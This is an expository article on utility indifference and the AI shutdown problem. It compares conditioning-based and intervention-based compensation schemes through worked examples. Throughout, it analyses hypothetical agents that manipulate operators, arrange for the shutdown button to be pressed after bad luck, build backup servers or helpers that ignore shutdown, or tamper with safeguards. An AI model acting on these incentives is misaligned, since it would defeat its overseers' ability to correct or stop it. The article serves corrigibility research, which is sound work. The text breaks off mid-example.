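# Evidential and causal counterfactuals in utility indifference

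## How compensation for shutdown works, and where a counterfactual enters

Utility indifference is a proposed method for designing an artificial agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. It applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it takes whichever action has the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Almost any such agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. Utility indifference cancels that reason by compensating the agent. If the operators shut it down, its utility function gives it the utility it would have got if they had left it running.

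*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI could take control of the detonator or the guard. But if its utility function valued the explosion exactly as highly as no explosion, it would gain nothing by taking control.

The wider design task is called the shutdown problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives it three parts: the agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not try to bring about or prevent the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. A halt command in the agent's code is not enough if the agent can rewrite itself. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a program still searching for the best way to reach its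 old goal will find that deleting the command is one of the better ways. Penalties for interference do not help much either, according to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) in *Corrigibility*. A penalty for deceiving the operators leaves the agent with an incentive to influence them, so it favours methods that the written definition of deception misses. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function under which the incentive never arises.

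### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduced the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action. The operators then either press the button or leave it, and the agent observes which they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may or may not be a shutdown. To plan, the agent works out which second action would maximise its utility after each possible observation, then picks the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices. The probability of a press may depend on the first action, which is a problem because the agent could use that action to lie to the operators or bolt a cover over the button.

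The model has two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is the operators' first attempt at writing down their own goals. They want a shutdown button because they do not fully trust U_N. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given and admit that this is unrealistic, because an agent halfway through putting up a building cannot safely drop the heavy machinery the moment a signal arrives. They use the model as a small test case for correction in general, and do not expect anyone to fit real agents with literal buttons.

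The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function. Beyond Thornley's three requirements, Soares and colleagues ask that the agent build helper systems and successors only if they also obey the button. The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

Suppose U_S assigns a fixed reward, c, to shutting down. An agent that maximised only U_S would behave the same way for any c that made shutting down score higher than not shutting down, because adding a constant to a utility function does not change the agent's choices. When U_S is combined with U_N, the size of c matters a great deal, because the agent can then compare the two branches.

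Suppose an agent expects 10 units under U_N if it works undisturbed, and its operators will press the button with probability 0.4. Its first action can be what Thornley calls Leave, Prevent or Cause. Leave does nothing to the button. Prevent lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, and Cause raises it to 0.9. In this example, Prevent and Cause also take effort that reduces U_N by 1 unit. If c is the agent's utility when the button is pressed, the expected utility of Leave is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × c, that of Prevent is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c, and that of Cause is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c.

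| Reward for shutdown (c) | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

With no reward, the agent accepts a loss to keep the button from being pressed, and with a reward of 20, it accepts a loss to get the button pressed. The second fault is at least as serious, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do something alarming so that the operators press it.

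Leave is the best choice only when the reward c is between 7 and 10.2. If the effort reduces utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.02, so the less utility manipulation takes away, the more closely the reward has to match the 10 units available in the other branch. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will take any utility-reducing action that makes a press less likely if the reward is low enough, and any that makes a press more likely if the reward is high enough.

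The designers may not know that c should be 10 when they build the agent, and even if they do, a fixed c will be wrong after any large piece of news about the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues give the example of the agent winning a lottery. If its prospects under U_N rise from 10 to 30 while c stays at 10, Prevent is worth 27.1 and Leave only 22. If they fall to 2, Cause is worth 9.1 and Leave 5.2.

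### What the compensation term does

Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with a variable one by adding a compensation term to U_S. Soares and colleagues describe this term as two corrections: a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have achieved under U_N without the press, and a penalty equal to the utility it expects under U_S with the press. If U_S awards 3 units for a clean shutdown and the agent's prospects under U_N are worth 10, the compensation is 7. It becomes 27 after the lottery win raises those prospects to 30, and minus 1 after the slump lowers them to 2. The pressed branch is therefore worth the same as the unpressed branch in all three cases, and the agent gains nothing by shifting probability from one to the other. If Prevent and Cause each reduce its utility even slightly, it prefers Leave.

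The penalty concerns the branch the agent is actually in once the operators have pressed the button, but the bonus is based on a course of events that never took place, and someone has to specify which one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) states the principle as giving the agent whatever reward it would expect if it had not shut down, then considers two implementations that both fit this description. One gives the agent the reward it expects at the point where it has already reached the button. The other gives it the reward it expects if it avoids shutdown altogether.

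The ambiguity made no difference in the lottery example, because the agent's prospects under U_N were the same whether or not the operators were about to press the button. But operators usually have reasons for pressing a button, and those reasons tend to bear on how well things would have gone. "Had nobody pressed it" can then mean two different things.

### Conditioning and intervention

A barometer illustrates the difference. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings storms, but the barometer has no effect on the weather. Suppose the pressure is low on 200 of 1,000 days. The barometer reads low on 180 of those 200 days and, wrongly, on 80 of the other 800. Storms follow on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of the rest, whatever the barometer reads.

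Conditioning on a low reading means keeping only the days that have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which the probability of A given B is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. Storms follow on 148 of the 260 days with a low reading, or 57 per cent, and on 7 per cent of the 740 days without one. Supposing a low reading in this way also changes what one believes about the air pressure, because low readings mostly come from low pressure.

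Intervening means setting the reading from outside, as when someone opens the case and pushes the needle down every day. This is written do(reading = low). Formally, it replaces the rule that normally determines the reading with a constant and leaves all the other rules unchanged. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this deletes every arrow that points into the barometer. The pressure is still low on 200 days in 1,000, so the chance of a storm is 20 per cent, the same as if nobody had touched the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* makes the same point with a randomising device that sets the dial. The setting then no longer depends on the pressure, so it no longer correlates with storms. The reading still has its usual effects, so a fisherman who stays ashore whenever the needle is low stays ashore on all 1,000 days.

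The shutdown button plays the same role as the barometer. Suppose an agent's project goes well half the time, yielding 10 units of U_N, and badly half the time, yielding 0. The operators press the button in 90 per cent of the bad cases and 10 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100 runs, 50 end without a press, and the project goes well in 45 of those. Conditioning on no press therefore gives an expected U_N of 9. Intervening to prevent a press doesn't change the project's chance of failure, so it gives an expected U_N of 5. The bonus is nearly twice as large with conditioning as with intervention.

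By conditioning on the button not being pressed, we can infer that the project would probably have been going well had nobody pressed it. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, from a supposed event to different causes for it, backtracking. An intervention rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals in a stricter sense, where one first learns what actually happened, here that the operators did press the button, and only then sets the variable. Since nine in ten pressed runs were failing anyway, the bonus would then drop to 1. The causal proposals for shutdown instead evaluate the supposition from the standpoint of the first action, before anyone has touched the button, so their bonus is 5.

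This difference hardly matters in Armstrong's original version. He wanted the agent to be indifferent to a chance event, preferably a quantum measurement, that would set off the explosives with high probability. He chose such an event because its probability stays constant and the agent cannot work out the result in advance. If it could, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. He also balanced utilities only between worlds with the same history up to the event. A quantum measurement shares no earlier cause with the agent's project, so conditioning on its result and intervening to set it give the same numbers. The numbers differ once the measurement is replaced by a decision that a person makes for reasons.

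### From human judgement to shutdown

A press is the fourth link in a chain of five:

human judgement → human decision → force on the button → press event → shutdown

The operators judge how the agent is doing, decide whether to request shutdown, and either push the button or don't. The button then goes down or stays up, and the agent shuts down or doesn't. The agent's first action can affect any of these steps. A flattering progress report can sway the operators' judgement, a locked door can keep them from pushing the button, a wedge under the button can stop it from going down, and a copy of the agent on another server can keep running after the button is pressed. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes the intention to press, the force applied to the button, and the state of the button. In *Human Control*, Carey and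 Everitt (2023) represent the human side with a single variable, the request, but separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, since an agent may be willing to stop but have already built something that won't.

Turning "had nobody pressed the button" into a formula requires three choices, one of which is whether to use conditioning or intervention. Evidential indifference computes the compensation by conditioning, while causal indifference builds the agent's objective from interventions. They are named after evidential and causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice that disagree about much the same question.

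Another choice is which link in the causal chain to suppose different. This may matter little for conditioning. If the button goes down exactly when the operators decide to press it, conditioning on no press keeps the same runs as conditioning on no decision to press. But intervening on the press has different effects from intervening on the decision, even when the two events always occur together. An intervention on the press cuts the arrow from force to button, so the button stays up even if the operators push it. An intervention on the decision cuts the chain earlier, so the button stays up because nobody pushes it. The Alignment Forum post intervenes on the button, and Carey and Everitt intervene on the request. *stop button towards a causal solution*, a LessWrong post, intervenes on whether people want to shut the AI down at all.

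The remaining choice is how much each branch should count. Under the combination in the table, the weights were the agent's own probabilities of a press and of no press, which its first action could change. A designer can instead fix the weights. Arbital describes a mixture in which U_N without a press counts for 0.75 and U_S with a press for 0.25, however likely a press is. Call the weight on the unpressed branch q and the weight on the pressed branch 1 − q. Carey and Everitt weight the two equally, while the Alignment Forum post leaves q open and recovers a variant of utility indifference by moving it very close to 1. The weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one branch against the other. Suppose that preparing an orderly shutdown lowers U_N by 1 if there is no press and raises U_S by 2 if there is. At q = 0.5, preparing loses the agent 0.5 and gains it 1, so it prepares, but at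 q = 0.75 it would lose 0.75 and gain only 0.5, so it does not.

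## Conditioning on the button not being pressed

Soares and colleagues compute the compensation by conditioning. In their three-step model, the combined utility function U depends on whether the operators press the button:

- without a press, U = U_N
- with a press, U = U_S + f(a1)

Here a1 is the agent's first action and f(a1) is the compensation term that goes with it:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not-Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]

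The first term is the bonus, averaged over the runs in which the agent takes a1 and nobody presses the button. The second is the penalty, averaged over the runs in which somebody presses it.

The definition is not circular, even though both averages depend on the agent's second action, which maximises U, and U contains f. Because f depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time the operators have pressed the button, and it does not affect which second action maximises U. The agent therefore picks the second action that maximises U_S, which means it does shut down after a press. The designers can work out the second actions first, then the averages, then f. An agent that acts more than twice needs a separate bonus and penalty for every sequence of actions and observations it might have been through, a complication that Soares and colleagues set aside.

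### What the agent maximises

Without a press, the average of U is E[U_N | not-Press; a1], since U is simply U_N there. With a press, it is

E[U_S | Press; a1] + f(a1) = E[U_S | Press; a1] + E[U_N | not-Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1] = E[U_N | not-Press; a1]

The U_S terms cancel, so both branches have the same average utility, E[U_N | not-Press; a1]. This is therefore the expected utility of a1, whatever the probability of a press. The agent takes the first action that maximizes it (Theorem 4 in the paper).

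In the earlier example, Leave is now worth 10, while Prevent and Cause are worth 9 each. The agent will not give up any U_N to change the probability of a press or to avoid changing it. It would melt down the robotic arm that the operators use to press the button if doing so gained it 0.1 units, even though it has no interest in the button.

U_S has no effect on the first action either, so the agent makes no effort to ensure that the machines it builds will also stop. Until the operators press the button, the agent behaves like one that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button. If presses came at random, this false certainty would distort the agent's plans without giving it a reason to touch the button, but the agent can influence which runs end in a press.

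### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show what goes wrong. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose the operators also press the button in a fifth of all runs, regardless of how the coin lands.

| Out of 100 runs | Heads, no press | Tails, no press | Heads, press | Tails, press |
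|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Build the arm | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If the agent watches, 80 runs end without a press and the coin lands heads in 40 of them, so E[U_N | not-Press] is 40 × 10 / 80 = 5. If it builds the arm, only 40 runs end without a press, and the coin lands heads in all of them. E[U_N | not-Press] is then 40 × 10 / 40 = 10, so the agent builds the arm.

The arm does not affect the coin, which lands heads in 50 of 100 runs either way. The total utility of the unpressed runs is also 400 in both rows. The average rises only because the arm moves 40 runs with zero utility into the pressed group. Conditioning discards that group and divides the same 400 by fewer runs.

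The compensation term then turns this improved average into utility for the agent. An agent that watches gets 400 units from the unpressed runs and a net 5 units in each of the 20 pressed runs, totaling 500. An agent that builds the arm gets the same 400, plus 10 units in each of 60 pressed runs, totaling 1,000. Most of the extra 500 comes from the 40 runs in which the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. Without the arm, those runs would have been worth nothing, but the agent now scores them as though the coin had landed heads.

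None of this contradicts Theorem 4. The agent still attaches no value to the probability of a press as such, but it cares which runs the presses occur in. It would give up nearly 5 units for the arm, since an arm that used up 4.9 would leave it with 5.1.

The incentive also works in the other direction. Suppose somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button when the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands tails, so the agent values leaving the arm in place at 0 and will dismantle it. Soares and colleagues point out that this could be disastrous when people, rather than an arm, press the button. Operators who distrust U_N may well press it when the agent is doing very well by U_N but they dislike the results.

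Suppose that half of all runs yield 10 units of U_N and half yield 0, and that the operators press the button in 90 per cent of the high-scoring runs and 10 per cent of the low-scoring ones. Out of 100 runs, 5 high-scoring and 45 low-scoring ones end without a press, so the agent, which conditions on no press, values its prospects at 1. That value would rise to 5 if the agent could confuse the operators into pressing at random, and to 9 if it could persuade them to swap the two rates and press mostly in low-scoring runs. The agent therefore has the strongest reason to tamper with the operators' judgement when they would otherwise press mostly in high-scoring runs, which is the case the button is meant for.

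### Provocation and improbability drives

An agent that cannot reach its button can still get the same benefit by other means. Soares and colleagues note that it may commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointing result, so that the operators press the button in those cases. It has to commit in advance because, once the coin has landed tails, it can expect 0 whether or not the button is pressed, and a compensation term recalculated then would also give it 0. The agent therefore needs a device or a change to its own code that will act on the bad news after its motive to do so has gone. Arbital describes a more general conflict, in which later versions of the agent recalculate the compensation using values that the present version does not approve of.

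The agent can apply the trick to outcomes far less likely than heads. A lottery ticket that loses 1 unit with probability 0.99 and wins 99 with probability 0.01 is worth nothing on average, because 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. But if the agent buys the ticket and also builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, then the ticket wins in every case where the button isn't pressed, so the agent values the plan at 99. The plan's value would equal the prize for any chance of winning above zero, even one in a billion.

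Fixing the branch weights removes the agent's motive to make a press more or less likely, but not its motive to correlate the press with bad news. Arbital calls a button used this way an "outcome pump" or "improbability drive", and gives an example in which an asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 0.99. The agent gives the unpressed branch a fixed weight of 0.75 and evaluates each branch by conditioning on whether the button is pressed. It then commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. Strikes now occur only in the pressed branch, which has a weight of 0.25, so the agent behaves as if it had cut the probability of a strike from 0.99 to 0.25. Under the 2015 formula, where only the unpressed branch affects the first action, it would behave as if it had cut the probability to zero.

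The lottery had already come up in 2010, in the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong post about Armstrong's original proposal. A critic argued that an agent indifferent to its own destruction should buy a ticket and arrange to die if it lost. Armstrong replied that his rule of comparing only worlds with the same history blocks this plan. An agent that triggers the detonator after losing receives −1, the utility of a world in which it also lost but the explosives failed. The plan is therefore worth 0, no better than not playing.

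The critic then proposed an agent that closes its eyes all day, so that it cannot tell a winning history from a losing one. Armstrong answered that the quantum measurement happens only after something has triggered the detonator, and by then the agent has lost in every world under comparison. The critic conceded. Armstrong had also proved that the method still works if the agent groups histories it cannot yet tell apart, because the measurement is independent of everything that came before it. The 2015 formula has neither safeguard, because it conditions on the press itself, which depends on earlier events, and averages over all the histories that lead to no press.

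### Bets against the press

Armstrong's safeguards do not give the agent accurate beliefs. In the same discussion, he agreed with another commenter that his agent would act as if the measurement were certain to spare it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent will take bad gambles. Their own agent also takes bad gambles, in its case about the button.

Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet that yields 0.01 units if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 units if somebody does. The bet doesn't affect whether anyone presses it. Without the bet, the two branches are worth 10 and 3 and the compensation is 7, as in the first section. With the bet, the unpressed branch is worth 10.01 and U_S falls from 3 to −997. The compensation becomes 10.01 + 997 = 1,007.01, so the pressed branch is worth −997 + 1,007.01 = 10.01. The agent gains 0.01 in both branches, so it accepts.

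If the chance of a press is 0.4, the agent loses 399.994 units on average by taking the bet. It would accept the bet at any probability of a press below 1, so a counterparty who expected a press could take everything it owned. The agent accepts because the minus sign in front of U_S cancels out any loss in the pressed branch. Arbital's rule of thumb is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

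*An impossibility proof relevant to the shutdown problem*, a LessWrong post, has a more extreme example, in which the agent stakes a million paperclips against one. The bet sits in a sealed container that nobody will open for 364 days, so it cannot influence the shutdown. The post goes on to prove that bad bets of some kind are the price of indifference, using two conditions that both sound reasonable:

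- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers it.

An agent that breaks weak indifference is in effect willing to pay to change the probability of the event.

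The proof uses an example of a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier will probably persuade the king he visits to surrender. He charges 0.1 units to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Destination and bet | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
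|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Northland, on Northland | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| To Northland, on Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| To Southland, on Southland | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| To Southland, on Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer the bet on Southland, which is worth 0.8, to the bet on Northland, which is worth 0.1. Weak indifference requires it to prefer carrying the Southland bet to Southland, because that saves the fee whoever wins. But if the courier goes to Southland, sane betting requires the agent to prefer the bet on Northland, and weak indifference requires it to prefer carrying that bet to Northland. There, sane betting again requires it to prefer the bet on Southland, so its preferences form a cycle. No agent with consistent preferences can therefore meet both conditions in every situation.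 The 2015 agent meets weak indifference because it ranks actions only by their value in the unpressed branch, so it must violate sane betting in some situations.

Whether designers should want both conditions is less clear. One commenter imagines an AI that could raise human intelligence either through careful trials or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Nobody is likely to press the button in either case, and the virus works faster, so an agent that bets sanely would choose the virus. The condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on whether the agent influenced that probability by changing what people want. The commenter concludes that a solution needs some kind of counterfactual.

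### When a press is certain or impossible

A conditional average also needs at least one run to average over. If an action makes a press certain, there are no unpressed runs, and E[U_N | not-Press; a1] is zero divided by zero. The action's value is then undefined, so the agent cannot compare it with other actions. If an action makes a press impossible, the penalty term is undefined instead. That matters less, because the agent will never receive the compensation and the designers can put any number there. The coin example avoids the problem only because the operators sometimes press the button themselves. If they never did, the compensation for watching would be undefined.

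A press can be certain in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the operators announce that they will press the button at six o'clock for maintenance, whatever the agent does. A press is then certain under every available action, so the formula gives the agent no basis for choosing among them.

A realistic agent would assign a small probability to the operators not turning up to press the button, but its whole plan would then depend on those rare cases. If the most likely reason for their absence is a fire in the building, the agent will spend the day preparing for a fire. Making their absence less likely does not help, because the agent values an action by what happens when the button is not pressed, however unlikely that is.

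### Compensating one observation at a time

An early reader of the 2015 paper proposed a repair that does away with the average over unpressed runs. In this version, the compensation depends on what the agent has actually observed, which in the coin example means both the result of the toss and the state of the button. Write o for that observation and b for a possible second action. After a press, the agent's utility is

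U = U_S + max_b U_N(a1, o, b) − max_b U_S(a1, o, b)

The first maximum is the most U_N the agent could achieve, given what it has done and seen, if it carried on with its normal work. The second is the most U_S it could achieve by shutting down well. Neither depends on the second action the agent takes, so after a press it still maximises U_S and shuts down. Its U_S then equals the second maximum and the two cancel, leaving the agent with the most U_N it could have achieved after the same observation. The calculation holds fixed the coin, the button and everything else the agent has seen, and changes only which utility function governs the second action.

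In the coin example, an agent that watches gets 10 units in each of the 50 heads runs and nothing in the 50 tails runs, whether or not anyone presses the button, for an average of 5. An agent that builds the arm also gets 10 in each heads run. When the arm presses the button after tails, the agent's compensation is based on tails and comes to 0. The average is again 5, minus the utility lost by building the arm, so the agent does not build it. The lottery plan is worth 0 for the same reason. The zero-probability problem also disappears, because the formula no longer divides by a probability.

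The agent's beliefs about the press are also accurate again. If the bet's 1,000-unit loss counts under U_N, the agent counts the loss in the pressed runs at its true probability and rejects the bet. It would still accept a similar bet on whether it shuts down, because it evaluates its first action as if it would keep working after a press.

The drawback is that the two branches no longer have equal value. In the first section's example, where the operators mostly press the button when the project is failing, the pressed runs average 1 unit and the unpressed runs 9. The agent now regards a press as bad news. This is harmless if the press only reveals a failure that has already happened, since preventing the press would not undo the failure. But if the press itself has consequences under U_N, the agent is no longer indifferent.

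Suppose an outsider promises the agent 5 units if nobody presses the button. Under the 2015 formula, Leave would be worth 15 and Prevent 14, so the agent would leave the button alone. With compensation for each observation, Leave is worth 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13 and Prevent is worth 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5, so the agent interferes with the button. As the war example suggests, an agent that bets sensibly on whether the button will be pressed will also give up some utility to influence whether it is pressed.

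The operators can create the same incentive without meaning to. The compensation after a press is calculated as if the agent saw the press and kept working. Operators who saw that happen would probably cut the power. Suppose this would reduce what the agent could still achieve from 10 units to 2. Leave is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and Prevent, after the 1 unit spent on it, is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Spending 1 unit on a hidden backup server that let the agent continue at full strength would be worth even more, at 9. The agent would build the server to support disobedience that will never happen, because after a real press it maximises U_S and shuts down.

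The designers could instruct the agent to leave out the operators' reaction and imagine that the operators see no button press to enforce. The agent would then be supposing a different state of the button and no longer just a different utility function after the same observation.

Soares and colleagues had observed that their agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck. This reminded them of evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis had criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". They suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and left the details to future work.

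## Intervening on the button instead

The smallest change that follows this suggestion is to keep the 2015 formula but compute the bonus with E[U_N | do(not-Press); a1] in place of E[U_N | not-Press; a1]. That is not enough in the coin example, where the agent still does better by building the arm. The coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent builds, so the bonus is always 5. An agent that watches the toss averages 5 in the 80 runs without a press and receives 5 in each of the other 20, for an overall average of 5. An agent that builds the arm receives 10 in each of its 40 unpressed runs and 5 in each of its 60 pressed runs, for an average of 7.

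The arm no longer makes tails count as heads, but in 40 runs it still replaces an outcome worth 0 with compensation of 5, so the agent would give up nearly 2 units to build it. The fault is now in the unpressed branch, where the agent can still raise the average by choosing which runs end up there. The compensation for the other runs also no longer depends on what happened in them, so intervention has to replace conditioning in both branches.

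### Taylor's objective

The researcher Jessica Taylor, who wrote the Alignment Forum post mentioned in the first section, proposed an objective in 2016 that does this. The agent picks the first action that maximises

q · E[U_N | do(not-Press); a1] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(Press); a1]

The first expectation is the average of U_N in a model where the button stays up whatever anyone does to it, and the second is the average of U_S in a model where the button likewise always goes down. The designers fix the branch weight q in advance. The formula doesn't include the probability of a press, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability, and no compensation term is needed.

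If the agent sees the button up, its second action is to continue its normal work, because it sees this only in the first model, where U_N counts. If it sees the button down, it shuts down, because it sees this only in the second model, where U_S counts.

In the running example, Leave is worth 10 under U_N, Prevent and Cause are worth 9, and a clean shutdown is worth 3 under U_S. At q = 0.5, Leave scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, and the other two score 6. If an outsider promises 5 units of U_N for an unpressed button, all three scores rise by 2.5 and Leave still scores highest, whereas the same promise led the agent with observation-by-observation compensation to interfere.

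U_S now has some influence on the first action, which it lacked under the 2015 formula. Suppose the agent can build a helper machine that either obeys the button or ignores it. The machine that ignores the button is worth 1 extra unit of U_N, but it would keep running after a press and lower U_S by 3. The 2015 agent builds the machine that ignores the button. At q = 0.5, Taylor's agent would gain 0.5 from that machine and lose 1.5, so it builds the obedient one. At q = 0.9, it would gain 0.9 and lose only 0.3, so it builds the machine that ignores the button, as the 2015 agent does.

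Taylor also considered setting q to the actual probability that nobody presses the button. That probability depends on what the agent does, which depends on q, so the designers need a value of q that equals the probability it produces. Here, any q above zero makes the agent choose Leave, after which there is a 0.6 probability that the operators don't press the button, so q = 0.6 is consistent. The agent still treats q as a constant and has no reason to try to change it.

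An agent with this objective will gather resources before the time when the button might be pressed and put off important decisions until afterwards. Resources are useful under either utility function, and a later decision can suit the one that applies. Suppose the agent can either commit a site to production, which is worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, or wait to see whether the button is pressed, which is worth 9 under U_N and 3 under U_S. At q = 0.5, committing scores 5 and waiting scores 6, so the agent waits.

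### The coin and the arm under intervention

Suppose the agent builds the arm and then evaluates do(not-Press). The coin lands heads in 50 runs out of 100. In the 50 tails runs, the arm strikes the button, but the button stays up. All 100 runs stay in the average, so E[U_N | do(not-Press)] is 50 × 10 / 100 = 5, the same as for watching. If the arm uses up 0.1 units, building it is worth 4.9, so the agent does not build it.

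The other cases from the previous section come out the same way. The table gives the value of each plan under U_N before subtracting any effort.

| Situation | Plan | Conditioning on no press | Intervening to prevent a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Watch | 5 | 5 |
| | Build the arm | 10 | 5 |
| Arm already set to press on heads | Leave it | 0 | 5 |
| | Dismantle it | 5 | 5 |
| Operators press mostly in high-scoring runs | Leave them alone | 1 | 5 |
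| | Confuse them | 5 | 5 |
| | Persuade them to press mostly in low-scoring runs | 9 | 5 |
| Lottery | Buy no ticket | 0 | 0 |
| | Buy one and press the button if it loses | 99 | 0 |

The third situation, in which the operators distrust U_N, matters most for safety. Under intervention, their judgement has no effect on the button in either model, so the agent gains nothing by impairing it.

The asteroid example showed that fixing q without intervening would not produce this result. Under intervention, the asteroid strikes with probability 0.99 in both branches, whatever the agent has committed to doing with the button.

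Intervention also gives an answer when a press is certain, as with the maintenance shutdown at six o'clock. The agent can still replace the rule for the button with "stays up" and work out what follows. Intervening doesn't change its beliefs about earlier events, so it doesn't infer that a fire kept the operators away.

### A hidden die

Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function, and Taylor's objective is not quite one. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes that can occur, while do(not-Press) refers to a world where the button stops following its usual rule. Taylor solved this problem by introducing a hidden three-sided die, whose faces can be called block, press and blank.

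Block and press each come up with a very small probability, ε. If the die shows block, an invisible mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. If it shows press, another mechanism pulls the button down. If it shows blank, which almost always happens, the button responds to force normally. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is q × U_N when the die shows block, (1 − q) × U_S when it shows press, and 0 when it shows blank.

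The expected utility of a first action is therefore

ε · (q · E[U_N | block; a1] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | press face; a1])

The factor ε multiplies every action's score equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Without ε, the score matches Taylor's objective, provided that conditioning on the die gives the same averages as intervening on the button.

Let c be everything that happens before the button moves, such as the coin toss, the building of the arm and the operators' thoughts. The mechanism affects later events only by holding the button up, so the average of U_N given block is the sum, over every possible c, of P(c | block) times the average of U_N given c and a raised button. The die is independent of c, so P(c | block) equals P(c), and the sum is exactly E[U_N | do(not-Press)].

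The coin example shows the difference between conditioning on the die and conditioning on the button. Suppose the agent has built the arm in 10,000 runs, and the die lands on block in 100 of them and on press in another 100. In the 100 block runs, the button always stays up and the coin lands heads 50 times and tails 50 times, so U_N averages 5. In the 9,800 blank runs, the button stays up 3,920 times, always after heads. An agent that conditioned on a raised button would average over all 4,020 runs where the button stays up, 3,970 of them with heads, and get about 9.9.

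The agent obeys the button even though it cares about only 200 runs in 10,000. When it sees the button up, it can rule out the press face, and nothing it does in a blank run earns any utility. Only block matters, so it maximises U_N. By the same reasoning, it maximises U_S when it sees the button down. It cannot distinguish the 200 runs it cares about from the 9,800 in which the operators control the button, so it obeys the button in those too.

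This imitation of an intervention depends on several properties of the die:

- **Independence from earlier events.** If cold weather or a shared power supply made the mechanism block the button in 3 per cent of heads runs and only 1 per cent of tails runs, then 150 of 200 block runs would have heads, and U_N would average 7.5 instead of 5.
- **No influence from the agent.** Suppose the two branches are worth 5 and 3, q is 0.5 and ε is 0.01. The agent's expected utility is then 0.04. If it could make the die show block every time, that would rise to 2.5, more than sixty times as much. The incentive to tamper would have moved from the button to the die.
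- **No effect except through the button.** If the blocking mechanism also sounds an alarm, the agent will plan for a world with an alarm in it, which is not part of do(not-Press).
- **Secrecy.** An agent that could see a blank face would know that its utility was 0 whatever it did. In 98 per cent of runs, it would have no reason to shut down when told to.
- **A probability above zero.** The die can be as heavily weighted towards blank as the designers like, but if block never comes up, conditioning on it means dividing by zero.

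### Armstrong's chance event

Using a chance event for this purpose goes back to the guard and the detonator in Armstrong's 2010 report. A quantum measurement between the detonator and the explosives comes out as 1 with probability p, setting off the explosives, and otherwise comes out as 0. Armstrong grouped possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. He left the utility of worlds with a 0 unchanged. From the utility of each world with a 1, he subtracted the average utility of the worlds with a 1 in its group and added the average utility of those with a 0.

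He then proved that the agent's decisions before the measurement do not depend on p. The designers can therefore set p so high that the agent survives the measurement only once in a billion times. The detonator almost always works, but the agent plans as if the explosives were going to fail.

In the chain of five links from human judgement to shutdown, Armstrong's measurement is between the press event and shutdown, and Taylor's die is one link earlier, between the force on the button and the press event. In the worlds that guide Armstrong's agent, somebody has triggered the detonator and the explosives have not gone off. Taylor's agent is guided through U_N by worlds where somebody may have pushed the button, but it has not gone down.

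The comparison has to use the chance event itself, not merely the fact that the agent survived. Suppose an agent builds a helper and then lies dormant, observing nothing. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material at random, presses the button if it gets 5 or fewer, and makes one paperclip per unit. The button is therefore pressed in half of all runs, and the press takes effect unless the rare chance event stops it.

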